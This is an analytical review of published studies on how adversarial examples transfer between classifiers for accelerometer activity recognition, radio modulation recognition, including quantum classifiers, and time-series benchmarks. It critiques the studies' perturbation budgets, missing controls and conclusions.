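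The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the source, so it better tests how close each target's windows are to a change of label. It changed the single tree's label for 44% of UCI windows, 39% of MHEALTH windows and 51% of Daily Log windows. For nearest neighbours and the support vector machine, the rates were 3% to 8% on all three datasets. The random forest was in between, at 30%, 12% and 12%, so voting among a hundred trees seems to make the forest much less vulnerable than a single tree. The saliency map attack, which alters only some features, also fooled the single tree more often than any other conventional classifier on every dataset.

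Many windows evidently lie close to one of the tree's thresholds, but without a random-noise control, the study cannot show whether the direction of the perturbation mattered.

### Steering the label to "sitting"

The differences between classifier families are clearer under targeted attacks. The next table gives the percentage of windows that each classifier labelled "sitting" after such an attack at ε = 0.5, first for BIM and then for its momentum version.

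| Target model | UCI, BIM | UCI, momentum | MHEALTH, BIM | MHEALTH, momentum | Daily Log, BIM | Daily Log, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network (source) | 99.32 | 96.30 | 98.50 | 97.53 | 92.29 | 81.64 |
| Support vector machine | 35.00 | 59.37 | 31.46 | 51.47 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 40.02 | 69.14 | 72.25 | 76.77 | 4.32 | 27.01 |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.56 | 30.95 | 26.48 | 47.56 | 4.03 | 9.61 |
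| Decision tree | 25.01 | 21.41 | 18.94 | 8.11 | 6.11 | 6.75 |
| Random forest | 41.59 | 54.92 | 5.18 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 5.90 |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that decision trees and nearest neighbours are more robust than the other families. The results of both attacks on the UCI data support this. On MHEALTH, the trees were still robust, but the momentum attack steered nearest neighbours almost as often as the support vector machine. On Daily Log, the support vector machine was the hardest to steer, and nearest neighbours had little or no advantage. The random forest went from 55% on one dataset to 1% on another under the same attack, so ranking the families from any one of these datasets would have been misleading.

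An attacker can make the tree fail but has little control over which wrong label it gives. On the UCI data, the untargeted attack changed the tree's label for 86% of windows, but the targeted attack produced "sitting" for only 25%, not far above the 17% that random labelling would give. This is probably because the attack moves the features in the combination that suits the source network, while crossing one of the tree's thresholds can lead to a leaf with any label. Logistic regression works more like a unit of the source network, and the momentum attack steered it more easily than any other conventional classifier on all three datasets.

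How much this resistance matters depends on the application. Sah and Ghasemzadeh mention a fall detector that calls for help. If such a detector has only two labels, any wrong label for a fall is the one the attacker wants, so resistance to targeted attacks adds no protection.

### Attacks computed on the tree and on nearest neighbours

All these rates for conventional classifiers are transfer rates. To test trees and nearest neighbours more directly, Sah and Ghasemzadeh also computed adversarial examples on those two models, again using the UCI data and ε = 0.5.

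FGSM applied to a smoothed copy of the nearest-neighbour classifier produced examples that fooled the original on 86.01% of windows. The same examples also fooled the support vector machine (85.74%), logistic regression (86.40%), the tree (85.32%), the forest (89.82%) and the dense network (77.35%). This contradicts any general claim that nearest neighbours resist attack, at least at this perturbation budget. Oddly, the examples worked about as well on most of the other models as on the one they came from. Either the six classifiers are vulnerable to perturbations in nearly all the same directions, or the perturbation is so large that its direction hardly matters. Only a test with random perturbations of the same size could distinguish these explanations.

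The result for the tree is harder to accept. One of the two attacks on it searches for the closest point that the tree labels differently, and Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe this attack as optimal. They report a success rate of about 40% on the tree and poor transfer to the other models. Yet BIM, computed on the dense network with the same nominal budget, fooled the tree on 86% of windows. With the same budget, an attack that really finds the closest point must succeed on every window where BIM does, because BIM's success proves that such a point exists within that budget.

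The two attacks may therefore have had different budgets. If the attack on the tree measured distance by the L2 norm, a limit of 0.5 would be much tighter than the same limit for BIM, which can change each of 45 features by 0.5, for an L2 distance of 0.5 × √45, or about 3.4. An approximate version of the search, or a point that lands exactly on a threshold without crossing it, could also explain the shortfall. Whatever the cause, the 40% is not evidence that the tree is robust. The poor transfer from the tree is equally weak evidence of robustness, since an attack that stops at the tree's nearest threshold won't necessarily move a window across another classifier's boundary.

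In 2020 the researchers recommended that designers of wearable systems use nearest-neighbour and tree classifiers where possible. The 2024 version omits this recommendation, but its conclusions still list both families as more robust.

### Other people, other body positions, other datasets

In the second half of the study, the source and target models are convolutional networks that differ only in their training data. Both take raw signal windows as input, and the perturbations are applied directly to the signal.

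To test transfer between people, Sah and Ghasemzadeh randomly split the participants in each dataset into two groups and trained one network on each group. Untargeted examples transferred well on UCI and MHEALTH and less well on Daily Log. Targeted examples mostly failed on all three datasets and never succeeded on Daily Log at any budget. The networks themselves also generalized poorly to new people in Daily Log, where the target network labelled 34% of the source group's windows correctly, compared with 62% for UCI and 81% for MHEALTH.

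The tests between body positions used MHEALTH, with budgets from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Source → target | Target's accuracy on unperturbed source windows | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest → left ankle | 18.75% | 0–40% | almost 0% |
| Right wrist → chest | 23.58% | up to more than 90% | up to 80% |
| Left ankle → right wrist | 19.89% | up to 98% | 0% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh explain the pattern by distance, saying that attacks transfer between sensors close together on the body, such as the wrist and chest, but not between sensors far apart. The targeted results fit this explanation, but the untargeted ones don't, because the highest rate of all is for ankle to wrist, which they count as far apart. They also tested each pair in only one direction, and transfer between two models can depend heavily on which one is the source.

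The middle column points to a more basic problem with these tests. The attacker starts from windows of the source's data, so the ankle network receives perturbed chest signals. It mislabels four out of five chest windows even without perturbation, and the success rate is computed only on the remaining fifth. A network that gives nearly every window from another body position the same label would produce a low success rate without being robust to the attack. In practice the ankle network would receive ankle signals, so the useful question is whether perturbations computed on a chest network would fool it on those.

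In the transfers between datasets, the momentum attack fooled the source network on 83% to 100% of windows. It had the following untargeted success rates on the target.

| Source → target | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI → MHEALTH | 0.19% | 0.97% | 13.09% | 40.23% |
| Daily Log → UCI | 8.51% | 20.32% | 41.32% | 74.73% |
| MHEALTH → Daily Log | 25.56% | 32.37% | 35.25% | 39.98% |

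The highest rate that any attack reached from UCI to MHEALTH was 40.23%, which required a budget of almost half the range. FGSM reached 82.52% from Daily Log to UCI at the same budget.

Targeted attacks from UCI to MHEALTH and from MHEALTH to Daily Log never succeeded. From Daily Log to UCI, the best targeted success rate was 11.70%, and success was highest at the smallest perturbation budget. Little of this success seems to have been transfer, because FGSM at ε = 0.1 made the Daily Log source network predict "sitting" on only 0.43% of windows, compared with 11.51% for the UCI target network. These windows were probably already close to the UCI network's decision boundary for "sitting", so almost any slight disturbance moved them across it.

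### Does a change of data matter more than a change of family?

Sah and Ghasemzadeh consider the similarity between the source's and the target's data the main reason for transfer. Their results seem to support this. With BIM at ε = 0.5, changing the classifier family but not the data left untargeted success at 80% or more on UCI and MHEALTH and at 52% or more on Daily Log. Success fell to between 8% and 36% when the dataset changed but the network design stayed the same.

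These two sets of figures come from different experiments. The comparison of classifier families perturbs features and uses a dense source network, while the comparison of datasets perturbs raw signals and uses a convolutional one. A shift of 0.5 in a feature is not equivalent to a shift of 0.5 in an acceleration, and the target models in the dataset tests classified windows unlike any in their training data. The comparison of families gives better evidence that the data matters, because its set-up stays the same. There, BIM's targeted success on the support vector machine fell from 35% on the UCI data to 0.09% on Daily Log, while the five conventional classifiers differed by less than 17 percentage points within the UCI data.

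Sah and Ghasemzadeh also tested whether the success of targeted BIM attacks is directly linked to how many features the source and target models share. As a sign of this overlap, they used each target's accuracy on the source's unperturbed test windows. They report that targeted success rises in direct proportion to this accuracy.

Several of the paper's results fit this explanation poorly. Between the two groups of MHEALTH users, the target labelled 81% of the source's windows correctly, but targeted transfer was low at every budget. From wrist to chest, the target labelled only 24% correctly, yet targeted success reached 80% with the best combination of attack and budget. The support vector machine was more accurate on Daily Log than on UCI, but it was also far harder to steer toward a chosen class on Daily Log. Shared accuracy may separate models trained on the same data from models trained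 on different data, but it predicts little about attack success within either category.

Based on these tests, the study recommends private training data, models personalised to one user, and large datasets recorded in daily life. The recommendation for large datasets relies on three datasets that differ in much more than size, and MHEALTH, the smallest, did not transfer more readily than UCI. The case for private data assumes that the attacker uses only a public dataset. The study's threat model also allows the attacker to query the target and train a source model on the answers, but none of the accelerometer tests includes that attack. Papernot and colleagues used it in 2016 to fool a hosted classifier without seeing its training data.

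### Perturbed features that no movement produces

Another weakness of the comparison of six families is that it perturbs features, which may produce a combination of values that no waveform could have. The contradiction can be less obvious than a mean above the maximum. For any signal, the square of the root-mean-square value equals the square of the mean plus the variance. A phone at rest might record a mean vertical acceleration of 1 g and a root-mean-square value slightly above that. If an attack raises the mean to 1.1 g and lowers the root-mean-square value to 0.9 g, no real signal could match both values, because its variance would have to be negative. Clipping does not prevent this, because it keeps each feature within its own range but ignores the relations between features.

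Some sets of perturbed features will correspond to a possible waveform, since many different waveforms share the same 45 values, but Sah and Ghasemzadeh do not report checking how many do. This could bias the comparison between classifier families. A linear classifier adds up contributions from all the features, so an attack gains from pushing each one in its most damaging direction, even if no waveform could produce the resulting combination. A tree may need only one feature to cross a threshold, which a real movement could often achieve. If attackers were limited to combinations that a waveform could produce, linear models might look safer while trees might not, which could change the ranking of the families.

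At this budget, an attack may change the correct label even when the altered signal is physically possible. Each feature's range covers every activity in the dataset. If the standard deviation of vertical acceleration runs from 0.01 g for lying down to 0.61 g for walking downstairs, an ε of 0.5 allows a change of 0.15 g. That may be enough to make a seated person's signal resemble a slow walk. If someone really moved that way, "walking" could be the correct label rather than a classifier error.

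Sah and Ghasemzadeh defend their large budgets by noting that the iterated attacks change each value by at most ε/50 per step, and by showing BIM examples that stay close to the original signal. But fifty steps in the same direction add up to ε, so the limit is the same as for FGSM, and the perturbation is smaller only where successive steps cancel. They concede that budgets for sensor signals need further work, because people cannot judge by eye whether a waveform's meaning has changed, as they can with a photograph. They add that an attacker could send any signal typical of the desired class, but an attacker with that much access could send a genuine recording of that activity and would not need an adversarial example.

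A fairer test would perturb the waveform first and compute the features from the result, as Hsain and colleagues did with photographs. Every family of classifiers would then be tested on signals that could exist, under the same perturbation budget. Sah and Ghasemzadeh write that they could not have trained the different kinds of classifier on raw data. But Usama and colleagues had done this with raw radio signals in 2019, and a window of 384 numbers is not much longer than those signals.

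### Attacks on raw motion signals

No published study appears to have run that test on motion sensors. Studies of attacks that start from the recorded signal have mostly compared neural networks with one another. Benegui and Ionescu (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification*, trained four convolutional networks, with 4, 6, 9 and 12 layers, to recognise which of 50 people was tapping a phone's screen. The input was 1.5 seconds of accelerometer and gyroscope readings, arranged as an image. They computed 2,000 adversarial examples on each network with each of four attacks.

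Adversarial examples computed on the 12-layer network raised the 4-layer network's error rate by very different amounts, depending on the attack. The error rate was 8.25% without an attack and 8.45% with DeepFool, which moves an input just over the nearest estimated boundary and stops. It was 16.85% with a gradient sign attack that grows until it fools the 12-layer network. The boundary attack, which starts with a large random perturbation and shrinks it, raised the error rate to 83.40%, and the saliency map attack raised it to 93.20%. All four attacks succeeded on nearly every example against the 12-layer network. Benegui and Ionescu did not hold the size of the perturbation equal across attacks, and they stopped the boundary attack after at most five rounds of shrinking, so size probably explains much of the spread.

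The direction of transfer also mattered. Saliency map examples computed on the 4-layer network fooled the 12-layer network far less often, leaving it with an error rate of 30.80%. Impossible inputs are a problem for the images too, because each image repeats every signal several times in different rows. An attack on the pixels can alter the copies of one reading in different ways, which no sensor could do.

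Sensor-specific attacks on raw signals have since become more effective. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a preprint that has not passed peer review, describes attacks on deep networks trained on MHEALTH in which the attacker controls one sensor at a time. The targeted success rate was 96.46% overall and 99.83% for accelerometers. The listed budget was 0.6 for this attack and 0.2 for the plain PGD it outperformed, so part of the improvement may come from the larger budget. Transfer rates between sensors were 28% to 42%, higher than the near-zero targeted rates between chest and ankle in the earlier study, though the two set-ups are too different to compare closely.

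Research on defences has also concentrated on neural networks. *WearGuard* (2025) cleans the signal before classification, and its evaluation covers several neural architectures under four attacks. Chathoth and Lee's *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) tests a range of classifiers, but its attack is a backdoor planted through the training data, so the results do not measure transfer.

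Conventional classifiers are still used. In *A Comparison of Machine Learning Approaches to Activity Classification Using IMU Data*, Anderson, Scheidt and Bassindale (2026) compared methods on a small, varied dataset from wrist and ankle sensors, and several conventional classifiers were more accurate than both deep networks.

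## Radio signals: conventional, deep and quantum classifiers

In the accelerometer comparison of six model families, the perturbations altered features, so the perturbed data may not have matched any possible movement. Radio researchers mostly avoid this problem by perturbing the recorded signal and giving every classifier the raw samples. Their experiments cover conventional classifiers, several kinds of neural network and simulated quantum classifiers, all trained to recognise a signal's modulation.

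### Modulation recognition

A radio transmitter sends bits by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier wave. A modulation is a rule that assigns a variation to each group of bits, and a receiver has to know the rule to recover the message. The transmitter can announce the modulation before each frame, but the announcement uses bandwidth, and an eavesdropper may not have access to it. A classifier that recognises the modulation from the signal alone does not need the announcement.

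At each instant, the receiver describes the wave with two numbers. The in-phase value, I, measures how strongly the wave matches a reference cosine, and the quadrature value, Q, measures how strongly it matches the same cosine shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If we plot I and Q as a point, its distance from the origin is the wave's amplitude and its angle is the phase. BPSK, or binary phase-shift keying, uses two opposite points, one for each value of a bit. QPSK uses four points spaced equally round a circle and 8PSK uses eight, while QAM16 and QAM64 use grids of 16 and 64 points that differ in amplitude as well as phase. In the frequency-shift schemes CPFSK and GFSK, the bits change how fast the point moves round the circle.

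Most of the experiments use RML2016.10a, a public dataset of synthetic signals with noise, light fading and small tuning errors. It has 220,000 windows, 1,000 for each combination of 11 modulations and 20 signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. Each window has 128 pairs of I and Q samples, or 256 numbers. The transmitted bits vary from window to window, so two QPSK windows can have quite different waveforms, and the classifier has to identify the features they share. At −20 dB the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal, so even a good classifier can do little better than guess.

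In these experiments, the researchers add the perturbation directly to the stored samples, whereas a real attacker would have to transmit it so that it reached the receiver synchronized with the signal. For most attacks, they also compute the perturbation from the received window, which includes receiver noise that an attacker could not know in advance. The results are therefore better evidence about the classifiers than about the danger to a working radio.

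### One dense network and eight other classifiers

In 2019, Usama and colleagues computed Carlini-Wagner examples on a dense network with four hidden layers and passed them to eight conventional classifiers. They used the dataset's eight digital modulations, which comprised 160,000 windows. The targets were nearest neighbours, a support vector machine with curved boundaries, a decision tree up to 12 levels deep, a random forest of only ten trees, two boosted ensembles, naive Bayes and linear discriminant analysis. The last two fit a simple statistical description to each class and choose the class under which the window is most probable. Naive Bayes treats a window's 256 numbers as independent within a class, while discriminant analysis assumes that every class varies around its average in the same way.

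Usama and colleagues conclude that the conventional classifiers are "equally vulnerable". They plot accuracy against signal-to-noise ratio before and after the attack and report a clear drop. But they don't support the claim of equal vulnerability with accuracy figures for any classifier in the text or in a table.

Equal drops in accuracy would not prove that the classifiers are equally vulnerable, because they start from different accuracies. Discriminant analysis is the extreme case. With random bits, I and Q values are positive about as often as negative under every digital modulation, so the average window of each class is close to zero and the method has almost no basis for telling the classes apart. Its accuracy before any attack was probably close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, so an attack could not lower it much.

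The result is also surprising because the attack, as Usama and colleagues describe it, requires no margin beyond the source model's decision boundary (κ = 0). On accelerometer features, Carlini-Wagner examples rarely fooled nearest neighbours or the support vector machine.

In *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021) attacked one convolutional network and tested the resulting examples on an ensemble of networks that all had the same design and type of input. With a margin of κ = 0, the source network labelled 16.53% of the perturbed windows correctly and the ensemble 75.25%. With κ = 10, the source's accuracy rose to 35.02% and the ensemble's fell to 41.94%. The larger margin made the attack fail more often on the source, but the examples that did fool the source were more likely to fool the ensemble too.

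If eight different classifiers did fail as badly as the source model at κ = 0, the perturbation may have been large. One possible cause is the scaling of the data. The published Carlini-Wagner attack keeps every input between 0 and 1, but about half of all I and Q values are negative, and Usama and colleagues do not mention rescaling them. Software that forced unscaled samples into that range would erase the negative half of the waveform, which would reduce any classifier's accuracy regardless of what the attacker had learned from the source model. This is only a guess, but the paper does not report the size of the perturbation or a control with random noise, either of which would have helped to rule it out. The experiment makes it plausible that all the families are vulnerable, but it does not show which are more vulnerable than others.

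### Neural networks of different designs

In *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2019) tested whether adversarial examples transferred to two deep networks, this time with an attacker who could only send queries. The targets were a convolutional network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps from earlier samples. The attacker trained a dense source network on the target's outputs for 10% of the test examples, much as Papernot and colleagues had done with a hosted classifier.

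They report a 60% drop in performance for both targets, but don't say whether this means 60 percentage points or 60% of the correct answers, or at which signal-to-noise ratio they measured it. They tested the targets only on examples that had already fooled the source, which tends to raise the transfer rate. They again give neither the perturbation's size nor a random-noise control. The equal figures for the two networks are therefore weak evidence about which design resists attacks better.

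In 2021, Sahay and colleagues compared four neural networks: a dense network, a convolutional network, an LSTM and a mixed network with convolutional layers followed by an LSTM. They used four modulations from RML2016.10a (CPFSK, GFSK, QPSK and PAM4, a four-level amplitude scheme) and four others, including BPSK, from a 2018 dataset. All signals in the main tests had a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB. The dense network and the LSTM correctly classified about 93% of the unperturbed windows from the 2016 dataset, and the other two networks more than 99%. All four exceeded 98% on the 2018 data.

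The size of an attack is given as a perturbation-to-noise ratio, the power of the perturbation relative to that of the noise already in the signal. Subtracting this from the signal-to-noise ratio, with both in decibels, gives the signal-to-perturbation ratio. For a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB, a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 0 dB gives a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 18 dB, so the perturbation has about 13% of the signal's amplitude. Raising the perturbation-to-noise ratio to 10 dB lowers the signal-to-perturbation ratio to 8 dB, or about 40% of the signal's amplitude. Sahay and colleagues consider a perturbation imperceptible up to a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 1 dB, where its power is about the same as that of the noise.

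On the 2016 data, BIM examples computed on any of the other three designs barely reduced the mixed network's accuracy while the perturbations were imperceptible. The LSTM resisted BIM examples computed on the mixed network at nearly every attack strength. On the 2018 data with FGSM, the dense network was the most resistant to examples computed on the other three. The most resistant design changed with the dataset and the attack, as it did for conventional classifiers on accelerometer data.

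Sahay and colleagues conclude that attacks do not transfer directly between designs, because every target kept a higher accuracy than the source. This is weak evidence, since the source faced a white-box attack and would be expected to do worse.

A more recent experiment shows the size of the gap more clearly, though only among transformers, networks that cut the signal into patches and learn how much weight each patch should give to every other. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, attacked a small transformer using all 11 modulations and 1,000 test windows at 10 dB. The two source models were a smaller and a larger transformer, with different patch sizes and numbers of layers.

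PGD examples from either source made the undefended target mislabel about 36% of windows at a perturbation-to-noise ratio of −10 dB. The signal-to-perturbation ratio was then 20 dB, so the perturbation had a tenth of the signal's amplitude. PGD computed directly on the target raised the error rate to about 63% at the same strength, judging by the differences Zhang and colleagues report between the defended and undefended models.

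Some of the 36% are errors that the target would have made on clean signals. At −20 dB, with a tenth of the perturbation power, it mislabelled about 21% of windows, including those errors, so the stronger perturbation added about 15 percentage points. The researchers' defence trains the small transformer on adversarial examples and makes its attention weights resemble those of a larger, robustly trained one. With this defence, the error rate at −10 dB was 20% for PGD examples from the smaller source, so the defence reduced errors about as much as a tenfold cut in the perturbation's power.

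### Changing the signal's representation

A receiver can change the form of the network's input instead of the network's design. Sahay and colleagues trained each of their four designs twice, once on the I and Q samples and once on the signal's discrete Fourier transform. The transform converts 128 pairs of samples into 128 pairs of numbers, each pair giving the strength and phase of one frequency. It loses no information and leaves the ratio of perturbation power to signal power unchanged. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from what the two networks learned.

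The difference was large on the 2016 data. An FGSM attack at a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, computed on the convolutional network that takes I and Q samples, cut that network's accuracy from 99.19% to 39.14%. The convolutional network that takes frequencies still labelled 89.50% of the same signals correctly. In the opposite direction, an attack on the mixed network's frequency version left it with 31.03%, while the version that takes I and Q samples kept 94.25%. (What they call FGSM scales the gradient to a fixed power and does not take its sign.)

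The recurrent designs benefited most from the switch on the 2016 data. At a ratio of 0 dB, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the LSTM that had not been the source, and more than 65 points higher for the mixed network. On the 2018 data at the same strength, the largest gains were 26 points for the LSTM and 14 for the mixed network. These gains were smaller partly because the attacks did less damage to the source networks, which left less accuracy to recover. But the share of lost accuracy recovered on the 2018 data also varied, from 28% to 89%, depending on the design and the direction of transfer.

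The next table gives percentage accuracies on the 2018 data at 10 dB, the strongest setting. Each pair of columns shows the source network, then the network of the same design that takes the other representation as input.

| Design | FGSM on I/Q network: source | Frequency network | BIM on frequency network: source | I/Q network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.74 | 70.67 | 43.04 | 63.63 |
| Convolutional | 43.81 | 87.18 | 61.51 | 74.17 |
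| LSTM | 54.19 | 85.55 | 68.02 | 74.65 |
| Mixed | 25.87 | 40.36 | 15.37 | 63.38 |

Every target does better than its source, but most lose a good deal of accuracy, and the mixed network's frequency version falls to 40.36%. Without a random-noise control, we cannot tell how much of this loss comes from transfer. The source figures are not entirely reliable either. Under BIM, the convolutional frequency network's accuracy was 62.08% at 0 dB, 59.89% at 5 dB and 61.51% at 10 dB. An effective attack should do more damage at ten times the power, so this one probably failed to find the most harmful perturbations.

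Mixing representations also worked well as a defence against an attacker who did not know about it. Sahay and colleagues combined convolutional and mixed networks using both representations, all trained with added random noise, and attacked them with BIM examples computed on a different convolutional network. At 8 dB on the 2016 data, that network classified 22.23% of the attacked windows correctly, while the combined ensemble classified 90.53% correctly. An ordinary ensemble, whose networks all shared one design and one representation, reached 25.94%, so adding more networks of the same kind barely helped here. A single network trained with random noise reached 47.86%, so noise accounts for part of the improvement, and diversity probably for much of the rest.

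The protection depends on the attacker not knowing that the receiver uses a Fourier transform. The transform is a fixed linear operation, so an attacker who knows about it can put it in front of the source network and compute gradients through both. Sahay and colleagues did not test this attack. Changing the representation is best understood as a way of making the target less like the attacker's source network, so it stops working once the attacker makes the same change.

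### How a variational quantum classifier works

Quantum classifiers differ more from convolutional networks than any of these designs do. Qubits are the units of a quantum computer. A list of numbers called amplitudes describes the state of a set of qubits, and the squared sizes of the amplitudes add up to one. Each extra qubit doubles the length of the list, so eight qubits have 256 amplitudes, exactly enough for one radio window.

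The variational classifier that Wu and colleagues tested in 2023 first scales the window's 256 numbers so that their squares add up to one, and loads them as the amplitudes. It then passes the qubits through 30 layers of gates. In each layer, three gates rotate each qubit by adjustable angles, and further gates link neighbouring qubits so that the state of one depends on the state of another. Finally, it measures the qubits to obtain the prediction. In a common version, used in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (West, Erfani and colleagues, 2022), the score for each class is the average result for one qubit, and the highest score gives the label. An ordinary computer trains the classifier by adjusting the angles to reduce the loss, much as it would adjust the weights of a neural network.

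In this common version the mathematics is simpler than the circuit. Gates act on the amplitudes as a linear operation, however many layers there are, and the average result of a measurement is quadratic in the amplitudes. The score for class k is therefore

sₖ(x) = xᵀMₖx / ‖x‖²

where x is the window and Mₖ is a matrix that depends on the trained angles and has eigenvalues between −1 and 1.

A perturbation with r times the amplitude of the signal can change each score by at most 2r. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 20 dB, r is 0.1, so no attack can move a score by more than 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. A convolutional network has no such built-in limit, because large weights can make its scores change sharply in response to small changes in the input. The limit prevents a window from being misclassified only if the correct class leads by a wide enough margin, which training does not guarantee.

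A second consequence is that the classifier's scores depend only on products of pairs of samples, in effect on the signal's power and on how samples at different times are correlated. A convolutional network can use more complicated patterns, and an attack on those patterns need not change the correlations much. This would explain why perturbations from a convolutional network might fail on the quantum classifier. A classifier of this form would also struggle to separate QPSK from 8PSK signals with the same pulse shape, because their correlations are the same on average.

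### Attacks between convolutional and quantum classifiers

Wu and colleagues used small tasks. One was to distinguish 8PSK from GFSK, and another added CPFSK as a third class. All the signals had a signal-to-noise ratio of 16 dB, with 5,000 training windows and 500 test windows per class. A third task used artificial square, sawtooth and triangle waves. The convolutional network used for comparison had one convolutional layer and about 133,000 parameters, while the quantum circuit had 720 trainable angles.

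On the three-modulation task, the convolutional network classified 96.7% of unperturbed windows correctly, and the quantum classifier 81.2%. PGD examples computed on the quantum classifier cut the convolutional network's accuracy to 43.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Examples computed on the convolutional network left the quantum classifier's accuracy almost unchanged as the perturbation grew. The same pattern held for FGSM and for a universal perturbation, a single waveform that the attacker adds to every window without knowing its contents.

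Under direct attacks of equal strength, however, the quantum classifier was generally only slightly more robust than the convolutional network, and its accuracy still fell sharply as the perturbation grew. The experiment therefore showed resistance to examples from one kind of source model, which an attacker could get round by training a quantum source model. The necessary computation is feasible, since Wu and colleagues did it by simulating the circuits on conventional computers. Perturbations from the quantum classifier were also harder to detect. A statistical test that compared each perturbed signal with genuine ones detected 2.4% of the quantum classifier's PGD examples at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 15 dB, compared with 28.1% of the convolutional network's.

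The fall to 43.4% also needs a random-noise control. Wu and colleagues trained both classifiers at a single noise level, and a perturbation at 15 dB roughly doubles the unwanted power in a 16 dB signal. Some of the convolutional network's drop could therefore come from more disturbance than it was trained on. The quantum classifier's stability is harder to dismiss, because it held up against perturbations of the same power.

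That stability may not depend on quantum physics. A conventional program can compute the same quadratic scores, and a support vector machine with a second-degree kernel can learn scores of the same form. If such a machine resisted the convolutional network's adversarial examples equally well, the robustness would come from the quadratic form of the scores, not the hardware. Wu and colleagues compared the quantum classifier only with a convolutional network, so they did not test this.

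Almost all of these results come from simulations of an error-free quantum computer. On a real device, errors accumulate with every gate, and the exact loading step needs about 973 gates. Wu and colleagues found that an approximate loading circuit with 155 gates lowered accuracy on the three-modulation task from 81.2% to 77.5%, but the classifier still resisted transferred adversarial examples. They also simulated a device on which each qubit had a 2% chance of a random error in every layer. Accuracy on clean signals dropped significantly, but attacks generated on the convolutional network reduced it little further.

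### Conflicting results from images

West and colleagues found the same one-way pattern with photographs and drawings in 2022. They simulated quantum circuits with 10 or 12 qubits and 200 to 1,000 layers, without errors in the main tests. The four tasks included recognizing handwritten digits, sorting ten types of clothing and telling ships from trucks. PGD examples made to fool a convolutional network also fooled a second network with a different design, but they mostly failed against the quantum classifier, even above ε = 0.2. Examples made to fool the quantum classifier also fooled both conventional networks. The physicist Muhammad Usman worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

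The quantum classifier was again less accurate than the convolutional network. On each set of 250 test images, its 200-layer version scored 83.2% on digits, 74% on clothing and 76.4% on ships and trucks, while the convolutional network scored 100%, 93.2% and 94.4%. This lower accuracy leads to false alarms in a detector that West and colleagues propose, which flags an image when a conventional and a quantum classifier disagree. On clothing, one such pair flagged 736 of 1,000 attacked images but also 227 of 1,000 clean ones.

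West and colleagues attribute the one-way transfer to differences in the perturbations. Those from the conventional networks looked like fine-grained noise, while those from the quantum classifier had recognisable content, such as sleeves added to a T-shirt or a filled gap between trouser legs. A perturbation that makes an object look more like another class should affect any competent classifier, whereas fine-grained noise affects only classifiers that rely on fine detail. This explanation also weakens the result at large budgets, because the new label may be correct for an image with visible sleeves. Adversarial examples from the 200-layer quantum circuit also transferred to a separately trained 500-layer one, though less well than examples transferred between the conventional networks.

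*RobQuNNs* (El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion about transfer. The researchers also used handwritten digits, but their model has only a small quantum part. A four-qubit circuit processes each two-by-two-pixel patch, encoding each pixel as a rotation of one qubit, and the four measurements become four features. The circuit's parameters stay fixed, and a conventional layer learns to classify the digit from the features of all the patches. The researchers do not name a quantum device or a simulator.

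FGSM examples from a convolutional network substantially reduced this hybrid model's accuracy, by similar amounts for all five circuits tested. Examples from the hybrid also fooled the convolutional network, but somewhat less effectively. Under direct attack, the hybrid was more robust than the convolutional network, by up to 60% at small perturbations. The quantum classifiers from 2022 and 2023 resisted transferred examples much better than direct attacks, whereas the 2024 hybrid had an advantage only under direct attack.

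The attacks may have transferred in the 2024 experiment because the quantum model and the convolutional network were alike, with the qubits making little difference. Both had fixed filters, produced the same number of features and passed them to the same kind of trained layer. They differed only in how they turned each small patch into four numbers, so their trained layers could easily have come to depend on similar features. West and colleagues' circuit, by contrast, computes quadratic scores from the whole image and has no trained conventional layer. Testing both quantum designs against the same convolutional source, with the same images and perturbation budget, would show whether this explanation is right.

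## Time-series benchmarks: convolutional networks and nearest neighbours

The accelerometer and radio experiments used only a few datasets each, and the most resistant classifier often differed between datasets. Researchers can repeat an attack on dozens of datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series from the University of California, Riverside. Each dataset has fixed training and test sets, so separate studies can use the same series.

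Some of the archive's data comes from sources other than sensors. The 85 datasets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked in 2019 include engine noise, heart signals and household electricity use, but also spectra of coffee and beef and computer-generated series. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi limited *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) to 42 datasets that the archive lists as sensor recordings, heart signals, eye-movement signals or measurements of blood flow and pressure.

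### From one convolutional network to another

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues computed their perturbations on a residual network (ResNet) with nine convolutional layers in three blocks and shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. The network averages each filter's output over time and computes class probabilities from these averages. With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowered its accuracy by an average of 43.2% over the 85 datasets, and BIM lowered it by 56.89%. The researchers then gave the same perturbed series to a fully convolutional network (FCN) trained on the same data. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM.

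The paper does not say whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but its results for the Beef dataset suggest percentage points. FGSM lowered accuracy there by 56.7% and BIM by 66.7%, which are 17/30 and 20/30. If the Beef test set has 30 series, as in the standard archive, these drops match 17 and 20 fewer correct labels. The network could have lost 56.7% of its correct answers only if it had labelled all 30 series correctly before the attack, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 56.7%. The FCN therefore probably lost 38.2 and 42.8 percentage points, and an even larger share of its correct answers.

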